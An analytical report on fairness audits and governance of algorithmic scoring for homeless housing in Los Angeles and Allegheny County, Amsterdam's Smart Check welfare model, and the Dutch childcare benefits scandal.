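Suppose four White and four Black applicants all later had an adverse event. The score had given the White applicants risks of 0.70, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40, which average 0.55, so their generalized false negative rate (GFNR) is 45%. It had given the Black applicants risks of 0.65, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.35, which average 0.50, so their GFNR is 50%. The calculation excludes people who had no adverse event, so a difference in how common adverse events are in each group cannot by itself explain the gap.

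The gap in this example is five points, but it can grow once officials set a cutoff. If they prioritise everyone scoring 0.60 or above, they reach two of the four White applicants and one of the four Black applicants, so the actual miss rates are 50% and 75%.

In Los Angeles the tools compared as follows, on the assessments that the team had set aside:

| | VI-SPDAT | New weights, accuracy only | Final version |
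|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| GFNR, White | 54.4% | 55.4% | 60.6% |
| GFNR, Black | 60.0% | 57.6% | 61.3% |
| GFNR, Latino | 57.3% | 55.1% | 60.8% |
| Gap, Black and White | 5.9 points | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| Gap, Latino and White | 3.2 points | −0.4 points | 0.2 points |

The first column shows that at least part of the racial gap in scores was error, which The Markup's data could not show. Among people who came to harm, the VI-SPDAT had given Black and Latino applicants lower scores than White applicants. The largest gap, 8.5 points, was for Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander applicants, but the test included only 127 of them.

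Better weights alone removed much of the gap between Black and White applicants but created new gaps. The version built only for accuracy missed people aged 60 and over 3.8 points more often than younger people, whereas the VI-SPDAT had slightly favoured the older group. A more accurate score may therefore not be a fairer one.

### How the researchers closed the gaps

To bring the remaining gaps below one point, the team used a known technique that changes the training records:

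1. Train a model on the real outcomes and calculate everyone's risk.
2. Among White people who had an adverse event, find those with the lowest calculated risk and relabel them as if nothing had happened.
3. Among people in the disadvantaged group who had no adverse event, find those with the highest calculated risk and relabel them as if they had had one.
4. Train the model again on the altered records, and test it on unaltered ones.
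5. Repeat with more or fewer changes until the AUC is above 0.60 and every gap is under one point.

The finished questionnaire does not ask about race. Race affected only the choice of how many points each answer earns, and those points are the same for everybody.

The adjustment is open to criticism because the generalized false negative rate (GFNR) rose for all three groups. It rose from 54.4% to 60.6% for white applicants and from 60.0% to 61.3% for Black applicants, whom the adjustment was supposed to help. The method appears to have made the rates more equal by missing more people in every group.

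That reading is too harsh, because the level of a GFNR depends on how points are converted into risks. Subtracting 0.05 from everyone's estimated risk would raise every group's GFNR by five percentage points without changing anyone's place in the order. When the number of homes is fixed, only that order affects who gets one. With the cut-off at the top tenth, the final version misses fewer people who will come to harm than the VI-SPDAT did. The gaps in GFNR between groups do matter for the order, and they shrank.

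The adjustment still reduced accuracy. The AUC fell from 0.64 in the version built only for accuracy to 0.60, a loss of more than a quarter of that version's gain over guessing. The gap between Black and White applicants shrank from 2.2 points to 0.7, and the new gaps by age and sex nearly disappeared. A reasonable person could reject that trade-off. The team chose the numerical targets itself, but it showed the trade-off to the advisory board and the planning group before finalising the tool, and it published the results for both versions. Otherwise, few applicants or officials could have known there was a choice.

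The audit also describes the GFNR as the percentage of vulnerable people whom the tool fails to recognise, which could mislead readers. Suppose 40 people in 100 will have an adverse event and the tool flags five people for priority. Even if all five are among the 40, the tool has missed the other 35, or 88% of the 40. A GFNR of 61% is useful for comparing groups, but it is a poor guide to how many people in danger will go without help.

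### Why nineteen questions

The statistical procedure needed only nine of the VI-SPDAT's 35 questions because the others added almost nothing to the prediction. When the researchers presented a nine-question version, the advisory board and the planning group objected that it was too short and left out important parts of people's lives.

The researchers then ran the procedure 1,000 times on resampled data, because when two questions carry much the same information, it may keep one and drop the other more or less by chance. They kept every question that was useful in at least one run, which produced a longer, final list of 19. Each question earns at least one point. Accuracy and equity stayed about the same.

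The board had a practical point, since the tool depends on people answering honestly. An applicant who has just left an abusive partner may conclude that the interview isn't serious if nobody asks about it. The extra questions add a few minutes to the interview and barely reduce the tool's accuracy.

The team made one larger correction by hand. The procedure had given 14 points to the question of whether police had detained the person for more than 24 hours in the past six months, while other questions got between one and three. The researchers cut it to five, which is still more than a fifth of the maximum score of 24. A recent arrest unsurprisingly predicts the target well, because the target includes sheriff's bookings. An applicant might fairly ask why a recent detention should bring them closer to a home than a chronic illness does, and the best answer is that the chosen definition of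 harm includes arrest.

### Weaknesses of the audit

Every result above depends on county records. Suppose Ruth's heart fails and an ambulance takes her to a private hospital. The county health department would have no record of the visit, so if the tool had given her a low score, the audit would count that as a correct prediction. The GFNR has the same problem because it covers only people with a recorded event. If one group uses private hospitals more, or the police stop another group more often, the groups' actual rates may differ even when their recorded rates are equal.

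The audit also covers only people who had been assessed. In the year to June 2020, about half of the people in the Los Angeles system had a VI-SPDAT score. Among those in contact with street outreach workers, 43% had one.

A more serious weakness is that the published audit did not test the new questions. Rice and colleagues calculated the new weights and their AUC of 0.60 from answers to the old wording, and the advisory board then rewrote most of the 19 questions. For example, the old questionnaire asked whether a person sold medications or didn't take them as prescribed. The new one asks only about selling them, but its point is still based on answers to the broader question. The researchers did run a pilot with 18 case managers and 49 clients. In it, 98% of the clients were comfortable with the process, and 55% of the 30 who remembered the VI-SPDAT preferred the new version. But the team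 did not keep the clients' answers, so the researchers cannot tell from the pilot how the new wording affects scores.

The board rewrote the questions so that people would reveal more. If the new wording works, scores will rise even though nobody's circumstances have changed, and more people than planned will pass any fixed threshold. Rice and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend regular checks.

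The audit also tested a model that replaced the questionnaire with about 100 facts about each person, including past use of county hospitals, benefits and jails. Its AUC was 0.831, far higher than the questionnaire's, and Allegheny County chose linked records partly for this reason. Some of that accuracy may be less valuable than it looks, because people who use county hospitals tend to go on using them. A model can therefore predict the next visit from the last one without doing much to identify who is in danger. Still, anyone who defends the questionnaire as simple and open should acknowledge that it predicts much less accurately.

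The researchers stress the last limitation most: "Fair prioritization is not the same as fair allocation of resources." Of the people who would pass a threshold of 17 on the new tool, 45% are Black, a higher share than under any VI-SPDAT threshold the team tried. But 51% of the people who actually received supportive housing from 2016 to 2018 were Black, so the Black share might have fallen if matchers had strictly followed the fairer score. Something else in the process, perhaps case conferencing or the conditions of particular buildings, had offset the bias in the old score, but the researchers had no data on what it was. Even when the score is fair, allocation parity and outcome parity can both fail.

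### The new tool and the empty apartments

The revised questionnaire is now the Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool, or LA HAT. Los Angeles County described a gradual rollout in which LAHSA would train staff during 2025 and each organisation would switch to the tool after its training. LAHSA also planned to evaluate the tool with an outside partner, Arc4Justice, and to include an analysis of the new scores by race. That analysis could fill the most important gap in the university audit because it would use answers to the new questions.

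By spring 2026 the county had taken over the training. Los Angeles County's *Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool (LA HAT) Training* (2026) lists a contact at the county's new homelessness department. It says the score can help staff connect a person to "the right type of housing", although Rice and colleagues had written that the score does not indicate any particular type. OrgCode had the same problem with the VI-SPDAT.

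The threshold has caused more argument than the questions. Rice and colleagues recommended that people with 17 or more points get a priority flag for supportive housing, and that people below 17 remain eligible. Applied to the old records, a threshold of 17 would have flagged about 5% of the people assessed, compared with more than 60% at the VI-SPDAT threshold of 8. (In The Markup's figures for 2021, only about a third of adults were in the top group, so either the share varied considerably or the two studies counted differently.) About 8% of the people assessed had received supportive housing within a year, and 12% within two. At those rates, there would be fewer flagged people than homes. That does no harm if the flag only gives priority, but if matchers treat it as a requirement, some homes will go unfilled.

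In July 2025, Los Angeles City Council members John Lee and Nithya Raman proposed a motion on vacant homes. They argued that a "somewhat stringent" threshold kept out people with lower scores who could move in at once, while people with higher scores waited for documents and approvals. They asked LAHSA and the city's housing authority to report on whether a recent cut in the threshold had filled homes faster. The motion does not include the old or new threshold, or specify which of the two questionnaires the cut applied to. In it, Lee and Raman also called CESTTRR a "new matching system", although the researchers had said it was not one.

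The complaint is plausible, but the threshold may be a smaller cause than the motion suggests. The 2023 rule already required identification and a social security number before a match. For many supportive apartments, applicants must also prove a disability, their income and how long they have been homeless, and gathering this proof can easily take weeks after the match. Lowering the threshold brings in more people who have their documents ready, but helping people with higher scores get their documents would also do that.

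Lowering the threshold could also undo some of the work on equity. The researchers compared false negative rates at every threshold from 14 to 20 and found that the racial gaps were smallest at 17 and grew steadily below it. They advised against changing the threshold until someone had collected new data and repeated the analysis. If the cut was to the LA HAT threshold, it went against that advice. It may still have been right, because an empty apartment is a more certain loss than a somewhat larger gap in error rates. To judge the cut, the council would need vacancy times from before and after the change, along with scores by race, but the motion requested only the vacancy times.

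The council's housing committee approved the motion on 3 December 2025 and sent it to the full council, according to the Los Angeles City Council's *Housing and Homelessness Committee Report* (2025).

### Who answers for the rule

Lee and Raman also objected that the city pays for many of these buildings but has no direct say in who lives in them. The CES Policy Council sets the policies for coordinated entry and advises LAHSA, but in practice, according to the motion, LAHSA held all the data and most of the power. The city and county each appointed half of LAHSA's board, and the federal court described how the city and LAHSA blamed each other when something went wrong.

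That arrangement is now ending, for reasons that have little to do with scores. The county began to move its money out of LAHSA in April 2025. HUD (2026) suspended LAHSA from federal funding on 11 June 2026, citing false statements, poor financial controls, nearly 2,300 housing sites that LAHSA could not document, and more than $2 million in federal funds that LAHSA had committed to the employer of its former chief executive's husband. None of the reasons HUD gave concerned how LAHSA had scored or matched people.

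The suspension nevertheless threatened the matching. A week later HUD barred LAHSA from its other duties for the local Continuum of Care, including running coordinated entry and its database. About 25,000 people in that database were waiting for permanent housing. LAHSA sued, and on 13 August Judge David Carter of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California blocked the suspension. He criticized LAHSA, calling its history with HUD a "joint partnership in failure", but found that HUD had not explained why it had to act immediately, after knowing about the problems for years and with a funding deadline weeks away. He kept LAHSA in its roles for the time being and ordered the Continuum of Care to invite applications for all those roles for the next funding year.

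An appeal court largely upheld LAHSA's position in September (*LAHSA to Remain as Lead Agency for LA Continuum of Care*, 2026). In October the members of the Continuum of Care voted to give the county the two roles still open, including data management (*LA Region Homeless Entity Awards LA County as Data Lead*, 2026). The lawsuit ended in November with a settlement under which the county takes over LAHSA's grants and administrative duties by 2027 (Hall, *LAHSA Settles Federal Suspension Lawsuit with HUD*, 2026).

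Financial oversight of LAHSA had real enforcement power, while oversight of its housing score depended mostly on journalists, researchers and requests for reports. LAHSA missed the council's deadline for a plan to make scoring fairer and carried on as before. But when HUD lost confidence in its accounts, LAHSA nearly lost the right to operate within weeks, and people waiting for homes could have lost the only office that matched them with housing.

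The handover could improve matters, since a single county department will be easier to hold responsible than an agency with two parent governments. It also risks losing unfinished work. LAHSA promised the evaluation of LA HAT scores by race, and the county will now have the data for it. The university team calculated the weights and recommended that officials revisit them regularly, but it does not run the system. If Ruth falls one point short, her caseworker should be able to find out who set the threshold, when they last changed it and what evidence they had.

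## Comparisons before and after deployment: Allegheny County and Amsterdam

The researchers who rebuilt the Los Angeles questionnaire tested it on old assessments whose outcomes they already knew. Such a test shows how well a score would have ranked those people, but not whether caseworkers will follow the score, how many applicants will lack the records a model needs, or whether next year's applicants will resemble the old ones. Answering those questions requires comparing real decisions before and after a change of tool, or trying the tool on live cases. A before-and-after comparison also includes the effects of everything else that changed in the same months, and a live trial is usually small.

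Researchers have compared Allegheny County before and after it introduced its housing score. Amsterdam ran a live trial of Smart Check, a model for detecting incorrect welfare applications. Smart Check was not used for housing, but it is relevant here because the city tested it unusually openly and then stopped using it.

### Scoring people from county records

Allegheny County used the VI-SPDAT until August 2020. Cheng, Drayton and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing*, report that the county's own analysis in 2018 had found that the scores did not significantly predict who would return to homeless services. The replacement, the Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA), normally asks the applicant no questions about risk. It draws on records that the county already holds, from the jail, the courts, child welfare, health care and earlier homeless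 services. The 2020 version produced a score in three steps:

1. Three models estimated a person's chance of a jail stay, a mental health hospital stay, and four or more emergency room visits within twelve months.
2. Each model gave a score from 1 to 20, which the software converted into at most five points.
3. The software added the points and sorted the totals into tenths, from 1 to 10, with 10 for the highest risk.

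The people most likely to get a place are single adults who score 10 and families who score 7 or more.

A person with few records would get a misleadingly low score, so the county also has a questionnaire, Alt-AHA. Its developers built it from the VI-SPDAT questions that best predicted the same three events. Workers must use it for anyone who has had a county identification number for less than 90 days, arrived in the county within the last 90 days, has not lived there consistently, or is fleeing domestic violence. The county then uses the higher of the two scores.

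This safeguard would probably miss Ruth, the applicant who sleeps in her car and avoids hospitals. The county's "quality indicator" measures the age of her county number, not what her record contains, so if she has had the number for ten years, her data is rated as good. A worker could still choose Alt-AHA for her and write down the reason, but no rule requires it.

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services estimated that about 5% of cases would have too little data for a score. In the data that Cheng and colleagues used, workers gave the fallback assessment, Alt-AHA, to 399 of about 2,200 single adults assessed after the launch, or 18%. They used it in some of those cases for other reasons, such as domestic violence, but its use was clearly not rare.

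A county coordinator, not the software, decides whom to refer to a housing provider. Staff can take a case to a conference if the score does not fit what the person has told them. But their discretion seems narrow. The county says it fills each vacancy with the highest-scoring household on the relevant list, and Cheng and colleagues note that strict eligibility rules limit workers' power to move anyone up or down. Staff have more influence through routine work such as keeping in touch with people. They remove from the list anyone they have been unable to reach for 45 days, unless that person is in a shelter or an outreach programme.

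### Five years without a homelessness target

In 2025 the county retrained the model and added a fourth event, a shelter stay or contact with street outreach in the next twelve months. That event now makes up half of the score, and the other three a sixth each. The county's Department of Human Services published the results in *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026). The VI-SPDAT figures below come from its FAQs.

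| Event within 12 months | AUC, VI-SPDAT | AUC, earlier AHA | AUC, updated AHA | Rate among everyone | Rate among people scoring 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health inpatient stay | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 12% | 29% |
| Four or more emergency visits | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 24% | 46% |
| Jail booking | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 16% | 39% |
| Further homelessness | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 32% | 58% |

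For five years, the county ranked homeless people for housing with a score that was barely better than chance at predicting who would still be homeless. The county had criticised the VI-SPDAT for the same failing, and the new tool was hardly an improvement on this outcome. In 2020 its developers had chosen three other events for it to predict, and these are only loosely related to further homelessness. Even after the retraining, the separate models for hospital stays, emergency visits and jail predict homelessness with AUCs of only 0.57 to 0.63.

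Routine monitoring could easily miss such a problem. The county checks incoming data for anomalies, compares new scores with past ones, and tests whether high scorers soon visit emergency rooms. A model that accurately predicts the wrong thing can pass all of these checks. Detecting the problem requires testing the score against outcomes outside its target. The county did this for deaths and found that people with scores in the top tenth were about twice as likely as everyone else to die within a year. The same test for homelessness in 2021 would have taken little effort.

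The county justifies the new target by arguing that rapid rehousing and supportive housing almost eliminate future homelessness, so ranking people by their risk of homelessness also ranks them by how much they would benefit. The update identifies more of the people who stay homeless, but not more people in danger of dying. Among people who score 8 to 10, the share with further homelessness rose from 41% under the earlier version to 56%, while the share who die within a year was nearly the same, at 4.5% under the earlier version and 4.4% under the update.

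The update also moves places from women to men. Women's share of the single adults who score 10 fell from 30% to 23%, and their share of the families who score 7 or more fell from 83% to 71%. The racial shares barely changed. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services explains the shift by noting that 38% of men experience further homelessness within a year, compared with 26% of women, and concludes that the update does not substantially shift resources. That conclusion is hard to accept when women lost nearly a quarter of their share of the top scores among single adults. Part of the difference in risk may also come from how further homelessness is defined, because a woman who sleeps on a friend's sofa or returns to a violent partner does not appear in shelter or outreach records.

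Applicants without records have gained little from the new target. Alt-AHA still predicts only the three original events well, with AUCs of 0.70 to 0.78, compared with 0.55 for homelessness. When the county uses the higher of the two scores, it is now comparing a score that is half about homelessness with one that is almost unrelated to it.

As written, the county's documents also contradict each other about race. The FAQs say that the model uses age and gender but not race. The methodology report, from the same month, lists race and ethnicity among 30 demographic features that the developers considered, and says that the homelessness model kept 29 of them. The cause may just be a careless table, but the county should settle the matter, because whether a public ranking uses race is a basic question for an auditor.

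When the county retrained the model, it faced the same problem as the Los Angeles researchers, which is that housing lowers the recorded risk of the people who get it. The county trained the model only on people who had received neither kind of housing, and gave more weight to those who resembled the people it had housed. Suppose ten applicants each had an 80% chance of a place. Eight get one and are excluded from the training data, so each of the remaining two counts as five people. The weighting works if the two are like the eight. If they missed out because they were in jail or nobody could find them, they may have been in more danger than the eight, in which case the model will overestimate the risk for similar people.

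The county tested the new version on assessments from March to May 2025, after the training data ended. In the following two weeks, 19.0% of the people who scored 10 had a shelter stay or contact with outreach, compared with 15.2% of those who scored 10 on the earlier version and 8.3% overall. Two weeks is a short time, but this is a stronger test than another one on old records because it uses assessments made after the training period.

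### The racial gap after the switch

The county commissioned a fairness review from the consultancy Eticas before the launch and published a written response in 2020. By the county's account, Eticas had few concerns about fairness and found that AHA did better than the VI-SPDAT for every protected group. The VI-SPDAT is an undemanding standard. Cheng and colleagues point out that the early evaluations could not show how the tool would affect decisions because they used data from before the launch.

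Cheng and colleagues studied the decisions using 6,542 assessments of Black and White single adults from January 2018 to March 2022, about two thirds of them from before the switch. They calculated AHA scores for both periods and checked whether each assessment led to enrolment with a provider of permanent supportive, rapid or transitional housing. Some enrolled clients may not move in, because they decline an offer or the provider does not find them a home.

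| | Black clients | White clients |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled, before AHA | 14.5% | 17.6% |
| Enrolled, after AHA | 19.5% | 23.3% |
| Assessed with Alt-AHA | 11.8% | 24.5% |
| Enrolled, if assessed with Alt-AHA | 15.4% | 30.0% |

The new tool removed the racial gap in scores that disadvantaged Black clients. White clients had averaged 8.4 on the VI-SPDAT and Black clients 7.5. On AHA, White clients averaged 6.6 and Black clients 7.1. But White clients were still more likely to get a place, and the gap grew from 3.1 to 3.8 percentage points.

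Most of the remaining gap was among people whom workers had assessed with the Alt-AHA questionnaire. For everyone else, the published figures imply enrolment rates of roughly 20% for Black clients and 21% for White clients. White clients were twice as likely to be assessed with Alt-AHA, mainly because the county held less data about them. The rule that the higher score counts may also have helped them. Among people with both scores, the two were uncorrelated, so a second assessment was rather like a second chance at a high score. If each score from 1 to 10 were equally likely, the chance of getting a 10 would be 10% with one score and 19% with two independent scores. The rule has a good justification, because a missing record should not count against anyone, but it favours whichever group the county holds less data about.

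Only 399 people were assessed with the questionnaire, too few to support further conclusions. White clients were also more often chronically homeless or disabled, which affects eligibility, while Black clients were more often veterans. After Cheng and colleagues adjusted for such differences, the racial gap among people assessed with Alt-AHA was no longer statistically significant, mostly because the estimate became less precise rather than because the gap shrank much.

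The clearest effect of the tool is that staff followed it. Before the launch, when nobody could see the AHA scores, a person's score had no relation to enrolment after adjustment for eligibility. Afterwards, each extra point raised the odds of enrolment by about a third. It is hard to explain otherwise why this link appeared just when staff began to see the scores.

The overall rise in enrolment is much harder to attribute to the tool. Pennsylvania issued a stay-at-home order in March 2020, the county launched AHA in August, and the order ended there in September. Enrolment had already risen during the order, as the county tried to reduce the number of people without a home. The share of chronically homeless clients also grew, from 25% to 35% among Black clients and from 30% to 39% among White clients.

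The main result therefore provides no evidence that the racial gap shrank, but it does not show that the gap stayed the same. Among people with AHA scores of 9 or 10, White clients were more likely to enrol before the launch, and this difference seemed to disappear afterwards. But the statistical test is too imprecise to distinguish a large improvement from no improvement.

One of the researchers led the development of AHA, another advised on its methods and a third had worked for the county as an intern. They disclose these ties, and the county could comment on the paper but not block it. Such ties would, if anything, bias them towards finding that their tool had narrowed the gap, but they found that it had not.

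The study also cannot show whether homes allocated using AHA went to the people who benefited most. A lottery among applicants with the same score could show this. Such ties are common because the score has only ten values and the county assessed more than 2,000 eligible households in 2019, an average of around 200 per score.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Caseworkers in Amsterdam screen welfare applications and pass doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, an algorithm to take over the screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more real errors and treat groups more equally. A scandal over childcare benefits had made such algorithms notorious in the Netherlands.

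Smart Check gave each application a risk score based on 15 facts, such as assets, previous benefits and the number of addresses on file. The model let staff see how much each fact contributed. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished MIT Technology Review article, reports that the consultancy Deloitte, the city's data protection officer and its Personal Data Commission approved the project. The city also assessed the project's effects on human rights and trained staff not to trust the score too readily. According to *Researchworthiness*, the model's public entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, one employee checks each flag, another investigates and a third decides.

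The people the model would screen opposed it. The Participation Council, which included welfare recipients and their advocates, advised the city in March 2022 to stop. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, too few to justify processing everyone's personal data in this way. The city dropped some variables the Participation Council had objected to, including age, and went ahead. Elected city councillors learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start.

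Amsterdam considered its welfare fraud model fair if the same share of each group faced a wrongful investigation. Other definitions can lead to the opposite conclusion about the same model, as figures in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* show. The first version flagged 53.0% of non-Dutch applicants, and a third of those flags were wrong, so it wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants. It flagged 34.6% of Dutch applicants, and 39.6% of those flags were wrong, so it wrongly flagged 13.7% of all Dutch applicants. The model was therefore unfair to non-Dutch applicants by the city's definition, but unfair to Dutch applicants if fairness means that flags are equally likely to be wrong for each group. The city chose its definition because a needless investigation harms the person investigated, which seems a sound reason.

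The city also measured bias in its caseworkers' decisions, which few public bodies do before introducing a model. The caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, while the first model wrongly flagged men and non-Dutch applicants more often. To correct the model, the developers gave more weight to past applications with real problems from people with a Western nationality and to those without problems from people with a non-Western nationality. They gave less weight to the rest. In tests on past applications, the gap by nationality nearly disappeared.

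The pilot ran for a few months in 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. Bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. According to Lighthouse Reports, it also flagged more people for investigation than before and was hardly better than caseworkers at picking applications with real problems. The model was also more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, a group the city had not checked.

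The city's account is more favourable. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, a city research site, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts of performance conflict, and the pilot's design makes it hard to choose between them. Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so there were no parallel human decisions to compare it with, but the Pulitzer Center article says that a person reviewed each application at the same time. Perhaps staff checked the flagged applications but did not independently screen the rest. If so, any comparison with caseworkers relies on figures from an earlier period, a weakness it shares with the Allegheny study.

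The journalists' and the city's accounts of bias are easier to reconcile. Suppose the pilot covered 800 women and 800 men and wrongly flagged 11% of the women and 9% of the men. The women's rate would be 22% higher, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five. The journalists could therefore be right that there was a gap in the pilot, and the city could be right that it couldn't tell whether the model had caused it. A trial of this size can reveal severe unfairness but could miss smaller differences, so it cannot show that a model is fair.

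No one knows for certain why the bias changed direction. More than half of the past investigations in the training data had found a problem, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was therefore too low, which would explain the extra flags but not why they fell on different groups. The Los Angeles questionnaire's developers also altered training records to close racial gaps, so even if their correction works on old records, it has to be tested again on new applicants.

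In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the project because the city could not rule out discrimination. The project manager had wanted about another year of testing. By then the city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Amsterdam's public register marks the model as out of use, but in September 2025 the entry still included claims, which did not reflect the pilot's results, that the model judged applications better than staff and treated most groups more equally.

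The journalists could check all this without seeing anyone's personal data. They sent code to city officials, who ran it on the real records and returned only totals, as Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains. This method depends on trusting the officials, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. The method would still suit housing scores, since privacy law is a common reason for refusing outsiders the records they need.

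Stopping the algorithm was easier for Amsterdam than it would be for a housing office, because the city could go back to its caseworkers and no one lost a home as a result. Allegheny County would have to rank its applicants some other way the next day, perhaps with a worse score. But Amsterdam's caseworkers were not neutral either, and the city has several times postponed a promised report on their bias.

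## Official inquiries and court judgments: the Netherlands

The journalists who examined Smart Check, Amsterdam's abandoned welfare model, depended on city officials to run their code and report the totals. An official inquiry with legal powers, by contrast, can demand documents, inspect computer systems and question ministers under oath. A statistical audit of a Dutch model for checking childcare benefit claims might have found that it flagged foreigners too often, but could not have revealed that a government lawyer had recommended a milder repayment rule years earlier, or that the benefits office had to save €25 million a year to pay for its extra checks.

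The records of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal show in unusual detail how a series of safeguards can fail, although the scandal concerned money rather than housing. Inquiries found that the tax administration had treated parents who had made small mistakes, or none, as fraudsters and had made them repay years of benefits. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, began its investigation after a tip in April 2017 that the benefits office kept lists of Dutch parents' second nationalities. In July the tax administration replied in writing that it had no such data and did not use nationality to select parents for checks. Almost two years later, inspectors visited the office and found a person listed in the system as both Dutch and Turkish. According to the authority's July 2020 report, *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen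 De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, the director admitted that the earlier reply had been wrong or incomplete. In January 2020 the system still held the second nationalities of 110,000 Dutch citizens.

### How the model chose claims to check

About 583,000 households received childcare benefit. The office pays it in advance and settles the amount after the year ends, so any mistake can turn into a debt. From 2013 a risk classification model helped decide which claims staff should check before payment:

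1. Developers trained the model on past claims that had turned out to be correct or incorrect.
2. The training produced a scorecard, which gave points for each of several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the home and the childcare provider.
3. Every month the software scored new claims and changes to existing ones, from 0 to 1.
4. The highest-scoring claims went to staff. One employee told the authority that this meant the top 100, while the office wrote that it checked, in principle, everything above 0.8 and then the next highest.
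5. An official examined each of these claims by hand and could ask the parent for documents. Payment might be delayed in the meantime.

The target was incorrect claims, which are much broader than fraud because they include those where a parent misreports her hours by accident.

The official who checked a claim manually could not see which indicators had raised its score. The tax administration confirmed that its staff did not know why the system had selected a case. An official who knows only that something about a claim is suspicious cannot tell whether the suspicion comes from an irrelevant fact and should be dismissed.

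One of the indicators was whether the applicant was Dutch. On the scorecard for May 2018, its two values were nine points apart. The director said that not being Dutch raised the risk score but was never enough by itself for a high score. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. A foreigner's right to the benefit depends on lawful residence, and for citizens of other EU countries on registration with a Dutch municipality, but the model checked neither.

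The scorecards show that the indicator was in use from March 2016 to October 2018, and the tax administration said it dated from 2013. The office removed it because retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict errors, and would presumably have kept it otherwise.

The authority found that the model treated anyone with a Dutch passport as Dutch, whatever other passport they held, although press accounts often say that it penalised dual nationality. Staff looked up second nationalities separately, when they followed up tips about organised fraud.

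It is less clear whether the model also scored claims for rent benefit, which helps tenants on low incomes, because the authority investigated only childcare benefit. But staff did count rent benefit claims by nationality. In July 2013 an official ordered a monthly count of applicants by nationality, to spot sudden increases, and the one surviving spreadsheet has a column for rent benefit. The employee responsible had deleted the others, citing data protection rules, but this one was in a colleague's files.

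### From a small mistake to an unpayable debt

A parliamentary committee investigated what happened to parents after a check. It questioned ministers and senior officials under oath in November 2020 and published Tweede Kamer's *Ongekend onrecht* (2020), whose title means "unprecedented injustice", a month later. (The Tweede Kamer is the lower house of the Dutch parliament.)

The most damaging rule was called all-or-nothing. If a parent had not paid the full personal contribution towards childcare, or a signature was missing, the office reclaimed the benefit for the entire year. For example, a mother whose childcare cost €10,000 might receive a benefit of €9,000 and pay only €800 of the €1,000 she owed. Under a proportional rule, she could keep 98% of the benefit, because 98% of the cost had been covered, and repay €180. Under all-or-nothing, she had to repay the full €9,000, which had already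 gone to the childcare provider. Parents on the lowest incomes received the largest benefits, so they also had the largest debts.

A parent who could not pay could normally ask for a personal payment plan. She might pay €50 a month for two years, or €1,200 in total. The office would then stop collecting, although for three more years it could deduct what she still owed from her benefits and tax refunds. But the office refused a plan if it thought the debt was due to "intent or gross negligence". She then had to pay €375 a month for 24 months, and if she fell behind, the tax administration could seize her car or force the sale of her home. Debt counselling services could also turn her away because of the office's finding.

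Officials applied the label freely. According to internal notes from 2019, past experience showed that about two thirds of requests for a plan failed because of it, often without a second official reviewing the case. A common reason for the label was that the parent had reported the end of childcare late.

Many parents entered this process as part of a group. In 2013 the tax administration set up a team called CAF to pursue people who organised benefit fraud, such as dishonest childminding agencies. When the team suspected an agency, the office could stop benefits for all the agency's customers and then demand proof from each. Senior officials called this the 80/20 approach because they assumed that 80% of the parents were at fault and 20% were innocent. The committee found no figures to support that ratio. In the CAF 11 case, the office pursued the parents even though investigators and prosecutors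 had concluded that the agency had not committed fraud. The National Ombudsman's report on that case covered 232 families.

The tax administration also kept a blacklist, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV). It had recorded some 270,000 people on the list by the time it shut the system down in early 2020. The parliamentary committee could not examine the list because its terms of reference excluded blacklists and risk profiles.

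### Safeguards that failed in turn

The first chance to prevent the disaster came in 2004, before there was any software. The Council of State, which advises on bills and contains the country's highest general administrative court, recommended letting the benefits office depart from the standard rules in distressing cases. The cabinet refused because it wanted the office to work mechanically, without exceptions to slow it down. Parliament considered adding a clause to allow such exceptions but passed the law without one.

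The law did not require all-or-nothing repayment. In 2009 the office asked the state's lawyer whether it could cancel the whole benefit when a parent had not paid the contribution. The lawyer recommended assessing each case individually and thought a proportional reduction was possible, but also said that a strict reading of the law, requiring full cancellation, was arguable in court. The office chose the strict reading and argued for it in court.

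Officials repeatedly raised concerns, with little effect. In late 2012 some of them advised the state secretary for finance, Weekers, against reclaiming every year's benefit from the parents in one case. Weekers wanted to be more lenient still and ask only for the missing contributions. But on 19 December the Council of State upheld full repayment. The same officials then advised that the law allowed no alternative, and Weekers gave in. Two years later officials proposed a milder rule to his successor, Wiebes, who supported it and offered to discuss it with the minister of social affairs if their staffs could not agree. The staffs could not agree, but nobody reminded Wiebes of his offer, and the discussion never took place.

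In March 2017 the benefits office's technical coordinator wrote a memo that described the office's errors and recommended compensation. Nobody told the minister, Wiebes, about it. That September, after a critical report by the ombudsman, parliament asked whether parents had suffered unnecessary harm, and Wiebes replied that there was no sign of it. Under oath three years later, he called this answer idiotic. Without the power to compel testimony, the committee might never have learned whether he had ignored the memo or had not seen it.

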